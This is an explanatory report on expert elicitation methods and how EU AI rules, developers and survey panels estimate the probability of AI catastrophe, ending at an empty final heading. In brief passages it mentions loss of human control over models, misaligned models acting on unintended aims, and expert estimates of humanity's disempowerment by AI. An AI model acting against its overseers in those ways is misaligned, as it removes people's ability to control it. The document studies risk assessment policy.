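# Does frontier AI risk assessment need formal guidance on expert elicitation?

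## What is formal expert elicitation, and what does guidance on it do?

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgments about an unknown quantity, usually as probabilities, together with their reasons. It grew out of decision theory in the 1950s. Government agencies have since used it to estimate the health effects of air pollution and the risk of accidents at nuclear plants, when a decision could not wait for data or adequate data could never exist. Assessors of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) are in a similar position. They cannot estimate risk by counting past AI catastrophes, and many of the capabilities that worry them do not exist yet. Agencies in the older fields wrote guidance documents on when and how to use expert elicitation. Whether AI needs such documents depends first on what a planned procedure adds to simply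 asking experts.

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) counts an exercise as expert elicitation only if it has an unambiguous question, a formal protocol, a summary of the evidence that every expert receives, a session in which the experts turn their judgments into probabilities, and a quantitative result. Even a committee of eminent experts does not qualify if it only reads the literature and writes down its opinion.

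### Neighbouring methods

An opinion survey estimates how views are spread over a population, so it needs a representative sample. Expert elicitation aims instead to find the range of responsible judgments in a field, as Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University explained in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014). The analyst therefore picks people from every major school of thought, including those with few members. So if two experts in ten hold a view, that does not make it 20% likely to be right.

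A forecasting tournament asks many entrants many questions and scores their forecasts once the outcomes are known. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Both work best when outcomes arrive soon, because forecasts cannot be scored or contracts paid until then. Elicitation does not require an outcome, so it can be used for AI catastrophes, but experts then lack the discipline that scoring imposes.

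AI researchers also use "elicitation" to mean capability elicitation, which is getting an AI model to show its best performance in a test, for example by giving it better prompts or access to tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist for this kind of elicitation, in which people test models rather than provide probabilities.

### One elicitation, in order

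The analyst first has to establish that the problem calls for experts, to avoid treating opinion as measurement. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, reserve elicitation for cases in which data are insufficient or unsuitable and more are unlikely to become available. Morgan adds that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for research, but is worth doing when a decision is due before the research can be finished.

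Specialists disagree about how much evidence expert elicitation requires. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) says in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018) that experts can quantify their uncertainty about any well-defined question, provided at least some relevant evidence exists. Morgan also requires that there be people with *predictive* expertise, and he doubts that such people exist where individual and social behaviour decides the outcome. His doubt applies to a good deal of AI risk, because that risk depends on what developers, attackers and governments choose to do.

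The next step is wording the question. EPA's test is whether a clairvoyant, who knows everything past, present and future, could answer it without asking what the questioner means. A homeowner's question about how much lead is in the soil "at my home" fails this test. After some back and forth, the question becomes what the lead concentration is today, in milligrams per kilogram, in the top two inches of soil inside the property line, excluding paved ground. Vague words in the answers cause the same problem. Morgan once asked members of the executive committee of EPA's Science Advisory Board what probabilities they attached to "likely". The minimum probabilities they gave ranged over four orders of magnitude, and one member's "likely" could overlap with another's "not likely".

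Hanea and colleagues report that five to twelve experts are enough for a fairly stable average. With fewer than five, one outlier can change the result a lot, and after twelve, each extra person adds very little. In the research they review, neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlate with the quality of judgments about uncertain facts, so they advise recruiting experts with varied knowledge and backgrounds. Variety also reduces the effect of motivational bias, the tendency of people with a job, an investment or a reputation at stake to skew their answers, often without noticing. Variety helps little if all the available experts share the same stake.

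Before the experts give any numbers, they all receive the same file of evidence. This is meant to counter availability bias, the tendency to judge an event probable when examples come easily to mind, which leads people to overestimate rare, well-publicised causes of death and underestimate common ones. Morgan used to bring a junior colleague who had just reviewed the literature and would point out when an answer conflicted with a published result. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the result. More often the expert knew of it but distrusted the instruments of the group that published it, and analysts want to record reasons like this.

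Training comes at the same stage and deals mainly with overconfidence. In 21 studies with over 10,000 questions, people gave ranges that they thought were 98% sure to contain the true value. The true value fell outside those ranges between 5% and 55% of the time, depending on the study, rather than the expected 2%. EPA describes significant improvement from practice questions with feedback when people judge the probability of separate events, but only marginal improvement when they give ranges for a continuous quantity. Hanea and colleagues caution that no formal study has proven the value of training within the established protocols.

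Then the analyst asks for the numbers. For a continuous quantity, these are usually quantiles, the values below which the expert puts, say, 5%, 50% and 95% of the probability. Morgan illustrates the interview with a colleague's drive to the airport. Asked for the longest it could take, the colleague answers 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers missing a flight when it took 60, and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan then asks for the minimum, then the probability of particular times in between, and finally a best estimate. The order matters because people who start from one figure adjust too little away from it, an effect called anchoring. An expert who begins with a best guess therefore tends to set too narrow a range around it.

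A one-off event has a probability rather than a range of possible values. Hanea and colleagues suggest still asking for a lower and an upper bound, to make the expert think of reasons for being wrong, but using only the best estimate in the analysis. They admit that nobody has properly tested whether this helps. An answer of 50% needs a follow-up question, because some people say "50-50" when they have no idea. In every format, the expert also gives reasons, so that a reviewer can check them against the evidence.

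All the main protocols keep these first estimates private, to limit groupthink and deference to whoever talks most confidently. They differ in the next step. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed early in the Cold War, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, for two or more rounds. The IDEA protocol replaces the summary with a facilitated discussion, after which each expert gives a second private estimate. In the Sheffield method (SHELF), the group agrees on one distribution. Discussion reveals misread questions and missing evidence, but it also makes the experts less independent, and a group trying to agree can settle on too narrow a range.

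Revision can also fail simply because experts don't do it. Baret, Révai and colleagues ran panels for the OECD in which computer scientists judged whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people. The experts completed a survey, met online for three hours, and were then invited to revise their ratings. None did, although many had described during the meeting how their views had shifted. Their recorded ratings therefore no longer reflected what they thought.

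### Aggregating, documenting and reviewing

Aggregation combines several judgments into one. Suppose three experts put the probability of some event at 1%, 2% and 30%. The median is the middle answer, 2%. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by three, 11%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives about 0.0101, 0.0204 and 0.4286. The cube root of their product is about 0.0445, and converting this back to a probability with odds/(1 + odds) gives 4.3%.

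The same experts have now produced answers that differ more than fivefold. The rules also react differently when one person changes their mind. Let the most sceptical expert go from 1% to 0.01%:

| Rule | Experts say 1%, 2%, 30% | Experts say 0.01%, 2%, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 2% | 2% |
| Arithmetic mean | 11% | 10.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.3% | 0.9% |

The median does not depend on how extreme the outer answers are. The arithmetic mean is determined mostly by the highest answer and barely changes if a small probability is replaced by a tiny one. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to that difference, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero. For rare disasters, where answers can span several orders of magnitude, the choice of rule for combining answers may matter more than the choice of experts.

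No rule for combining experts' estimates is best in principle. EPA cites a review in which simple averages performed about as well as more elaborate methods. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert does not. Morgan generally prefers to show the decision-maker the spread of estimates rather than combine them, because if experts hold different theories of how something works, the pooled figure may represent nobody's view (none of the three experts above believes anything close to 11%).

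Documentation lets outsiders see such choices, and peer review makes someone responsible for examining them. In practice, documentation is often inadequate. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the British body that appraises medical treatments. Of these, 23 used some form of expert opinion, which supplied 173 parameters, but only four appraisals gave specific detail on the method.

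### Three kinds of AI question

The steps above fit some AI questions much better than others, and they are hardest to apply to the probability of a catastrophe. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" fails the clairvoyant's test until somebody specifies a number of deaths or a sum of damage, a deadline, and what counts as AI causing it. Even with careful wording, there is no record of similar events to draw on, and Morgan's doubt about whether anyone has predictive expertise here remains.

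The date when a capability arrives is a continuous quantity, so an expert can give quantiles, which are the years by which the capability is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have arrived, with some probability left over for never. Some of these dates will pass soon enough for researchers to check the forecasts. The definition of the capability has to cover how hard testers must try to elicit it, because capability elicitation changes what a model appears able to do. The AI Security Institute reports that good technique can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Two forecasters with identical beliefs about AI could name different years if one imagines a model given a plain prompt and the other imagines a model with tools and many attempts.

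The third kind is a single parameter in a risk model, which breaks a harm into steps or factors and combines estimates for each. An example is the share of untrained people who complete a given laboratory procedure with an AI model's help, compared with the share who complete it without. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) report in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* that parameters are the most common subject of elicitation in that field, so AI assessors would have the most practice to borrow here. One technique they could borrow comes from a Dutch study of *Campylobacter* bacteria on chicken carcasses. Experts could not sensibly estimate the model's coefficients, so the analysts asked about quantities the experts did know and calculated the coefficients from the answers. The weakness of eliciting parameters is that even good estimates cannot fix a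 flawed model, such as one that omits a route to harm.

### Degrees of guidance

Guidance ranges from advice to law. An advisory paper describes good practice but does not require anyone to follow it. EPA's white paper is advisory. The task force stated that the paper was not official EPA policy because the task force had not formally sought the views of outside parties. An advisory paper can still come to be treated as a standard if nothing replaces it. *Review of SEE guidelines*, a supplement to a British health-research report, says that elicitation researchers widely cite one agency's white paper as a "de facto guideline", although nobody completed the revised version and the agency has issued nothing to replace it.

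A handbook gives instructions, as EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) does for each stage from defining the problem onwards. Handbooks can also allow less than the full procedure. EFSA's later *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) accepts semi-formal and minimal versions, as long as assessors still define the question, choose suitable experts, review the evidence, take measures against bias and record the reasons. Some handbooks also set a default, such as the British Medical Research Council's protocol for health care, which prescribes individual elicitation and equal weights but allows analysts to do otherwise if the setting justifies it.

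A reporting standard lets assessors choose their method but lists what they must disclose, such as the exact question, the experts' interests, each person's answer and the rule for combining the answers. An assessor could still publish the 11% from the example above, but readers would also see the individual answers of 1%, 2% and 30%.

A binding rule has a consequence for non-compliance, such as rejection of a safety assessment. It can require a particular method or only require disclosure, and current evidence better supports requiring only disclosure. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) found that recommendations on almost every choice of method lacked empirical support. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to compare the main protocols. A regulator who made one protocol compulsory would therefore have trouble showing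 that it works better than the others, but could require disclosure without knowing which protocol is best.

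## Where do AI rules and developers already rely on expert probabilities?

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. These risks arise specifically from the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act gives little detail on how to assess them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, provides that detail. Companies that sign the Code must examine at least four risks: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

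The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta said it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, but a company that does not sign must still prove its compliance another way.

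The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Some concerned model safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Code's wording on risk estimates therefore has some legal weight, even though signing the Code is voluntary.

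A signatory describes how each risk could come about, gathers information, tests the model, models the risk, and estimates its probability and severity. It then compares the result with acceptance criteria it wrote beforehand. Tests can show a lot about what a model can do, but much less about how many people will try to misuse it, how often defences will stop them, or when a more dangerous model will arrive, so somebody has to judge these.

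### Dates for the next risk tier

Measure 1.1 of the Code comes closest to requiring an elicited forecast. Each company divides a risk into tiers based mainly on what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a company might put models that speed up a skilled hacker in one tier and models that carry out whole attacks unaided in the next. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

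The company then estimates when it "reasonably" foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. It must justify the estimate and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

This question suits experts fairly well, as do other questions about when a capability will arrive. But the measure attaches no probability to "reasonably foresee". Suppose a company's researchers put a 10% chance on passing the tier by March 2027, 50% by December 2027 and 90% by the end of 2029. The company could defend any of these three dates as the one it reasonably foresees. If it reports "March 2027 to the end of 2029", readers cannot tell whether that range is meant to cover 80% of the probability, as it does here, or nearly all of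 it.

The measure also doesn't specify whose forecast it is. The date could be the median of twenty researchers' private answers, or one executive's guess. The company also controls part of the outcome, because it decides when to train its next model and how much computing power to use, so the forecast is partly a statement of its plans. An analyst running a formal elicitation would probably separate the forecast from the plans by asking for the date assuming the company follows its current training plan.

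Once a model is on the market, companies must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months and use their best efforts to collect information that bears on their forecast dates. Each revised framework lists what changed and why, and the AI Office receives every version unredacted. The Office could therefore keep a record of each company's forecasts and compare them with what happened. The Code does not direct it to do so, or direct companies to score their own forecasts.

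It does contain one provision related to calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for weaknesses in its assessments, and the provision gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example. A company can hardly know that accuracy unless someone has kept the old estimates and checked them.

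### Experts as one source among many

Measure 3.1 covers information that does not come from testing a particular model. It lists eight kinds of method, including web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, forecasts of general trends, and expert interviews or panels. The company chooses which methods to use and how far to take them, provided the effort is appropriate to the risk. Both a half-hour phone call with one professor and a twelve-person Delphi study could count as expert interviews. The forecasting examples concern algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy use rather than harms, so a company would need a further judgment to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from them.

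This list includes experts as a source of information, which the company must take into account when it estimates probability, a separate duty under Measure 3.4. If an outside panel put the chance of some harm at 5%, the company could read the panel's reasons, disagree, and report 1%. That might be sensible, since the company may know of safeguards that the panel did not. It is less clear whether the AI Office would learn of the 5%. Companies must report the results of their analysis and any information relevant to understanding them. That arguably includes the panel's figure, but no provision explicitly requires them to report it.

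### "State of the art" without a method

For risk modelling, Measure 3.3 requires methods that are at least "state of the art". The Code's glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever the developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate the risks. This standard works tolerably well for a mature technique but gives little help where developers have not agreed on a best practice.

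*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that there is no consensus on the state of the art in risk modelling. It compares two leading proposals. One builds scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely and how severe each would be. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on those feeding into it, so that a later stage of a cyberattack can be made conditional on the earlier ones. Such a network needs many probabilities, and the paper lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated ones from experts among the method's weaknesses. It also describes a third framework, which sorts risks into bands and records the assumptions behind each. A company could argue that any of the three is state of the art.

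The Code's drafters describe finding the most effective methods as an evolving challenge, and a method fixed in 2025 could have become an obstacle by now. That is a reason to leave the method open, but it also means that two companies can follow the same measure and produce results that can't be compared.

Measure 3.4 adds to that problem by requiring an estimate of the probability and severity of harm but allowing it to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The examples include a single word such as "moderate", a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, and a range of percentages set against a range of damages in euros. Words like these raise the problem that Morgan found with "likely". Two companies could fill in the same cell of the matrix even if "unlikely" meant one in ten to one of them and one in ten thousand to the other. For a harm of €10 billion, the expected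 loss would be €1 billion in the first case and €1 million in the second.

A company with very little evidence may reasonably prefer a word to a number that looks more precise than it is. It could still state the range of probabilities the word stands for and the period they cover, but the measure requires neither. The period also matters when a company gives numbers, because a 1% chance per year and a 1% chance over a model's lifetime are different risks.

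### Strict rules for tests, few for judgments

The Code is not vague about everything. Its appendix on model evaluations, the tests that developers run on their models, goes into a good deal of detail:

| | Tests of the model | Judgments about probability and dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualifications | Examples given, such as a PhD or three years of relevant work | None given |
| Outsiders | Independent evaluators take part, with some exceptions | Optional |
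| Time | At least 20 business days suits most risks | None given |
| Quality | Accurate in the test setting, informative about the outside world, and reproducible | "State of the art" |
| Disagreement | Agreement between human graders is one example of what to report | None mentioned |
| Record | Methods, scores, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs | The estimate with a justification |

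The fifth row shows the gap well. A company can show that a test was sound by, for example, reporting how often two people agreed when grading a model's answers. But no measure mentions agreement between people judging the probability that the model will help somebody cause mass casualties, although their disagreement probably matters more to the release decision.

The difference may reflect what the drafters could write down. Developers had been testing models for years and had established techniques, while few had published probabilities of harm. But a test result becomes a risk estimate only once somebody has judged how test performance carries over to real attacks, and that judgment may lack rigor even when the test is rigorous. The AI Office has since done more work on testing, which was already the stronger side. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited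 experts to a workshop on how independent and how qualified outside evaluators should be.

Some of the Code's general provisions do apply to expert judgment. Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessments, and of their reasons for choosing a method that they rely on as state of the art. The AI Office can request this material, so it could ask a company who produced an estimate, from what evidence and by what procedure, without any change to the Code. The detail it received would depend on what the company recorded at the time, and no measure explicitly requires companies to record the experts' individual answers or the rule for combining them.

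Measure 8.1 covers who is responsible for managing risk. One way for a company to comply is to have an executive who does not also run research or product development support and monitor risk management, including conducting risk assessments. This gives some protection against commercial pressure, though the executive can still rely entirely on the judgments of colleagues who share the company's interests. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this part of the Code and turns it into a detailed checklist, using practice from other safety-critical industries. It shows how the AI Office can later add detail to a loosely worded measure, and nothing in Measure 3.4 obviously prevents the Office from doing the same there.

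Outsiders see much less than the AI Office does. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny. If a published summary leaves out the forecast tier dates, nobody outside the company except the AI Office can check them later.

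### The plan for a shared forecast

The AI Office has started to look for a better way to produce the dates. On 27 March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, presented at the third meeting of the signatories' Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Participants discussed having each company submit forecasts twice a year, which would be anonymised and then combined. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, from the civil society digital policy project CADE, describes the intended result as an overall industry view that companies could update regularly and use in their risk assessments. The AI Office said it would propose a concrete approach.

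Pooling would combine what each company alone knows about its own progress, and anonymity would let companies share a date without revealing their training plans to competitors. The plan would also be the first regular elicitation attached to the Code. Whether the combined figure meant anything would depend on choices that the discussion left for later.

First, the companies would need a common definition of what they are forecasting, such as a set score on a named test, with an agreed level of capability elicitation. Each company writes its own tiers, so two companies that both answer "2027" may be talking about different capabilities.

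They would also need to decide whether they want the date when a typical company reaches a capability or the date when the first one does. Suppose three companies have median dates of 2027, 2028 and 2030 for the same capability. The median of the three is 2028. But the company with the 2027 median has a 50% chance of getting there by then, so the chance that at least one company does is at least 50%, and the median date for the first arrival is 2027 or earlier. A government preparing for a new kind of cyberattack needs this earlier date, and an average of the companies' answers would mislead it.

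Anonymity also prevents anyone from finding out which companies forecast well and giving their forecasts more weight. The AI Office could solve this by keeping a confidential record of which company made each forecast. It would be harder to hide the names from the companies themselves. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under these obligations, and in a group that small, companies may be able to tell who made an unusual forecast.

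Measure 1.1 allows companies to consider aggregate forecasts when they estimate their own dates. If every company looks at the last aggregate before submitting its next estimate, the forecasts will converge, and that agreement will look like stronger evidence. The AI Office could collect estimates privately before companies see the aggregate, as the older protocols do. It could also ask each company for the range of estimates among its staff, which a single company-wide figure hides. Companies would still have a stake in the answer under any such procedure.

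There is little sign so far of the promised approach. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises the next meeting, on 17 July, and does not mention forecasting. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the AI Office presented a review of technological developments to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Such a review would help forecasters as part of the evidence file that every expert reads first, but it is not a forecast. In 2025 the chairs warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for monitoring frontier AI development, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit. Without such staff, the office would struggle to run an elicitation or to question the numbers that companies sent in.

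### State law and developers' own ratings

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, calls for developers to assess severe risks but largely leaves the methods undefined, according to Jackson and colleagues. They say the same of the EU's rules and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers signed at a summit in Seoul. A developer whose experts disagree would find very little in any of these about what procedure to follow.

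Developers therefore decide for themselves how to express a risk and how much of it to accept. But the Code requires them to set their acceptance criteria before the release decision, which makes it harder to move the threshold once the results are in. Two companies could still agree that a model carries a 1% chance of some catastrophe, and one could release it while the other held it back. Writing about the Code in July 2025, CSET noted that companies almost never defined acceptable levels of risk in their risk management.

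Published ratings tend to be in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a new model, gives a "low" rating to the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. A rating this vague would satisfy Measure 3.4, but a reader who sees only the word cannot tell whether the people who chose it were close to unanimous or whether a minority would have said "moderate". If that minority included the staff who know the model best, a board deciding on release would want to hear from them before relying on the rating.

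Some companies' frameworks also contain what the AI Office calls marginal-risk clauses, which cover cases where a developer considers going further because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories at the July meeting to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

A clause like this changes the quantity that experts must estimate. Say a company estimates that the chance of a catastrophe over the next year is 1.8% with the competitor's system in use, and 2% if it also releases its own model. The company can then argue that its release adds only 0.2 percentage points. But both estimates are uncertain, and an error of half a point in either one is more than twice as large as the difference between them. If the same experts make both judgments, some of their errors may cancel out, but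 the company would have to ask about the two cases together and record the reasoning that links them. An assessor who received only the 0.2 figure couldn't check whether the company had done this.

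## Why do estimates of AI catastrophe differ so much, and can policy use them?

Developers mostly rate catastrophic risk in words, but several research groups have asked experts for numbers, and the answers differ widely. In late 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of those risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About half a year later, another expert panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Taken at face value, the two results imply that each of the 18 risks is over thirty times likelier to cause a catastrophe than all AI risks together.

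The 0.3% comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In 2022 the institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated with superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records on short-term questions. According to Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute, 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters took part. The research group AI Impacts uses a simpler method, a questionnaire for people who publish at leading AI conferences.

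| | MIT Delphi study | LEAP | Persuasion Tournament | AI Impacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Late 2025 | May–June 2026 | June–October 2022 | 2023 |
| Participants | 272 experts | AI experts, with superforecasters and the public for comparison | 89 specialists, 80 superforecasters | 2,778 AI researchers |
| Selection | Specialists who rated only risks in their own field | Experts picked from industry, academia and policy | Specialists in several existential risks; forecasters with good records | Published authors who chose to reply |
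| Catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | The same 10% threshold, with extinction as a separate question | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment |
| Horizon | 2030 | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None, or 100 years |
| Format | Three rounds, probabilities spread over five levels of harm, mean reported | Survey, median reported | Four stages of forecasting and debate, median reported | One questionnaire, median reported |
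| Result | 18 of 24 risks at 10% or more; highest 21.5% | 0.3%, 2% and 5% | By 2030, specialists 0.35%, superforecasters 0.01%; by 2100, 12% and 2.1% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |

### What counts as a catastrophe

Much of the gap between the MIT study's estimates and LEAP's comes from how each defined a catastrophe. LEAP's definition required AI to kill more than 800 million people, while the MIT study's included a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody.

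Lowering the threshold for catastrophe raised the LEAP experts' median estimate about thirtyfold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that they put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage at 62% by 2050. In the same survey, they gave a 2% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity over the same period.

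The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event would come by 2031 if it comes by 2050. Taking a quarter of 62% gives about a 15% chance by 2031, though multiplying two medians is only a rough method. That is close to the MIT panel's figures, but the MIT panel still seems more pessimistic because its figures are for single risks and its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher.

The MIT study and LEAP both define harm by deaths or money, so an expert can answer about whichever threshold is easier to reach. That would probably be money in the MIT study, where the threshold is a million deaths or $100 billion, equivalent to $100,000 per life. In LEAP it would probably be deaths, since the threshold for its smaller event is 50 deaths or $100 billion, equivalent to $2 billion per life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm,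 and that the harms listed at each level may not be equally bad. On their scale, "severe" financial losses also stop at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.

Coverage of the paper rarely includes such details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance, within five years, of AI acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing harm "that could kill millions". But the experts' answers also covered purely financial disasters and harm to democracy or privacy, so 20% was not their estimate of the chance of millions of deaths.

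Readers also can't calculate a total for all AI risks from the study. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 came from the same event, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high total, since they did not ask for one and the outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

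The estimates also differ in their assumptions about policy. For the MIT figures, experts assumed that governments and companies would add no further AI-specific safeguards. When they instead assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. LEAP's 0.3% is not conditional on any particular policy, so it includes each expert's guess about how governments will respond. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give different numbers because one expects new laws.

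### How the question is put

The answer format can matter even more than the definition. Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed members of the public about the probability of human extinction by 2100. In their original report, people who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who saw examples of rare events and answered with odds, in the form "1 in X", gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times lower.

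A likely explanation is that most people have no settled opinion about such small probabilities and take cues from the questionnaire. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 seems suitably small for an unlikely event, but it looks enormous next to a list of freak accidents. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a separate survey of 395 Americans, also found a median of 5%, for extinction within 100 years. The results may match because both surveys asked the same kind of question.

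The experiment's participants were members of the public, so it doesn't show that experts are as easily swayed. But experts' answers do depend somewhat on wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and others for the chance that this happens because humans fail to control AI. The median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, even though the second outcome is one case of the first and so can't be more likely. Different researchers answered each question, so no one contradicted themselves. Respondents also tend to give round numbers, and when many answers are 5% or 10%, a small change in who replies can double the median.

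The MIT experts had to divide 100% probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no idea might divide it evenly, giving catastrophe 20%, which is close to the study's highest figure. The experts' answers did differ between risks, and this similarity doesn't show that they were guessing. But a scale with three levels, or with two more levels above catastrophic, might well have produced different figures. Saeri and colleagues themselves say that small changes to the scale could push individual risks across the 10% line.

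They also report means, while the other panels report medians. A few very high estimates can raise a mean substantially but barely change a median, so part of the gap could come from a few very worried people.

### Who answers, and where they really disagree

The MIT panel's members came from 37 countries and from academia, industry, government and civil society, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But each expert rated the severity of risks only in their own field, and people tend to specialise in a danger because they think it is serious. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the order changed. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked 20th by severity but 8th among the concerns.

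The 2022 AI Impacts survey may over-represent researchers who worry about AI, because only 17% of those invited replied and the worried ones may have been more willing to respond. In the tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with doing the most good, and many of its members consider human extinction from AI an urgent problem. The difference in attendance doesn't show which group was right, because people may join the movement after becoming convinced by the evidence on AI risk.

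Comparing the tournament with LEAP gives a rough idea of how much recruitment affects the estimates, since the same institute ran both and used the same 10% threshold. The tournament recruited specialists in existential risk, who gave 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. LEAP recruited from a wider range of people who work on AI and its effects, and its experts gave 2% and 5%. Opinions could also have changed in the four years between the two, but LEAP's experts think that fast progress raises the risk, so the fast progress of those years would more likely have raised the later figures than lowered them.

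Selection and format cannot explain all of the disagreement. In the tournament, specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same months, yet their estimates still differed almost sixfold for catastrophe by 2100 and eightfold for extinction. They had four months to persuade each other and incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group moved the other much. If the cause had been a misread question or missing evidence, the participants should have discovered it in four months of argument.

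The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate, as described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps and to past cases of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics distrusted long chains of reasoning and thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly.

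Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. LEAP's experts gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical work. We will know in 2030 which scenario was closer. But a fivefold difference is far too small to explain a 250-fold gap on its own. People can also disagree about whether a given AI system will kill anyone, even if they agree on when it will arrive.

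### The case against using the numbers

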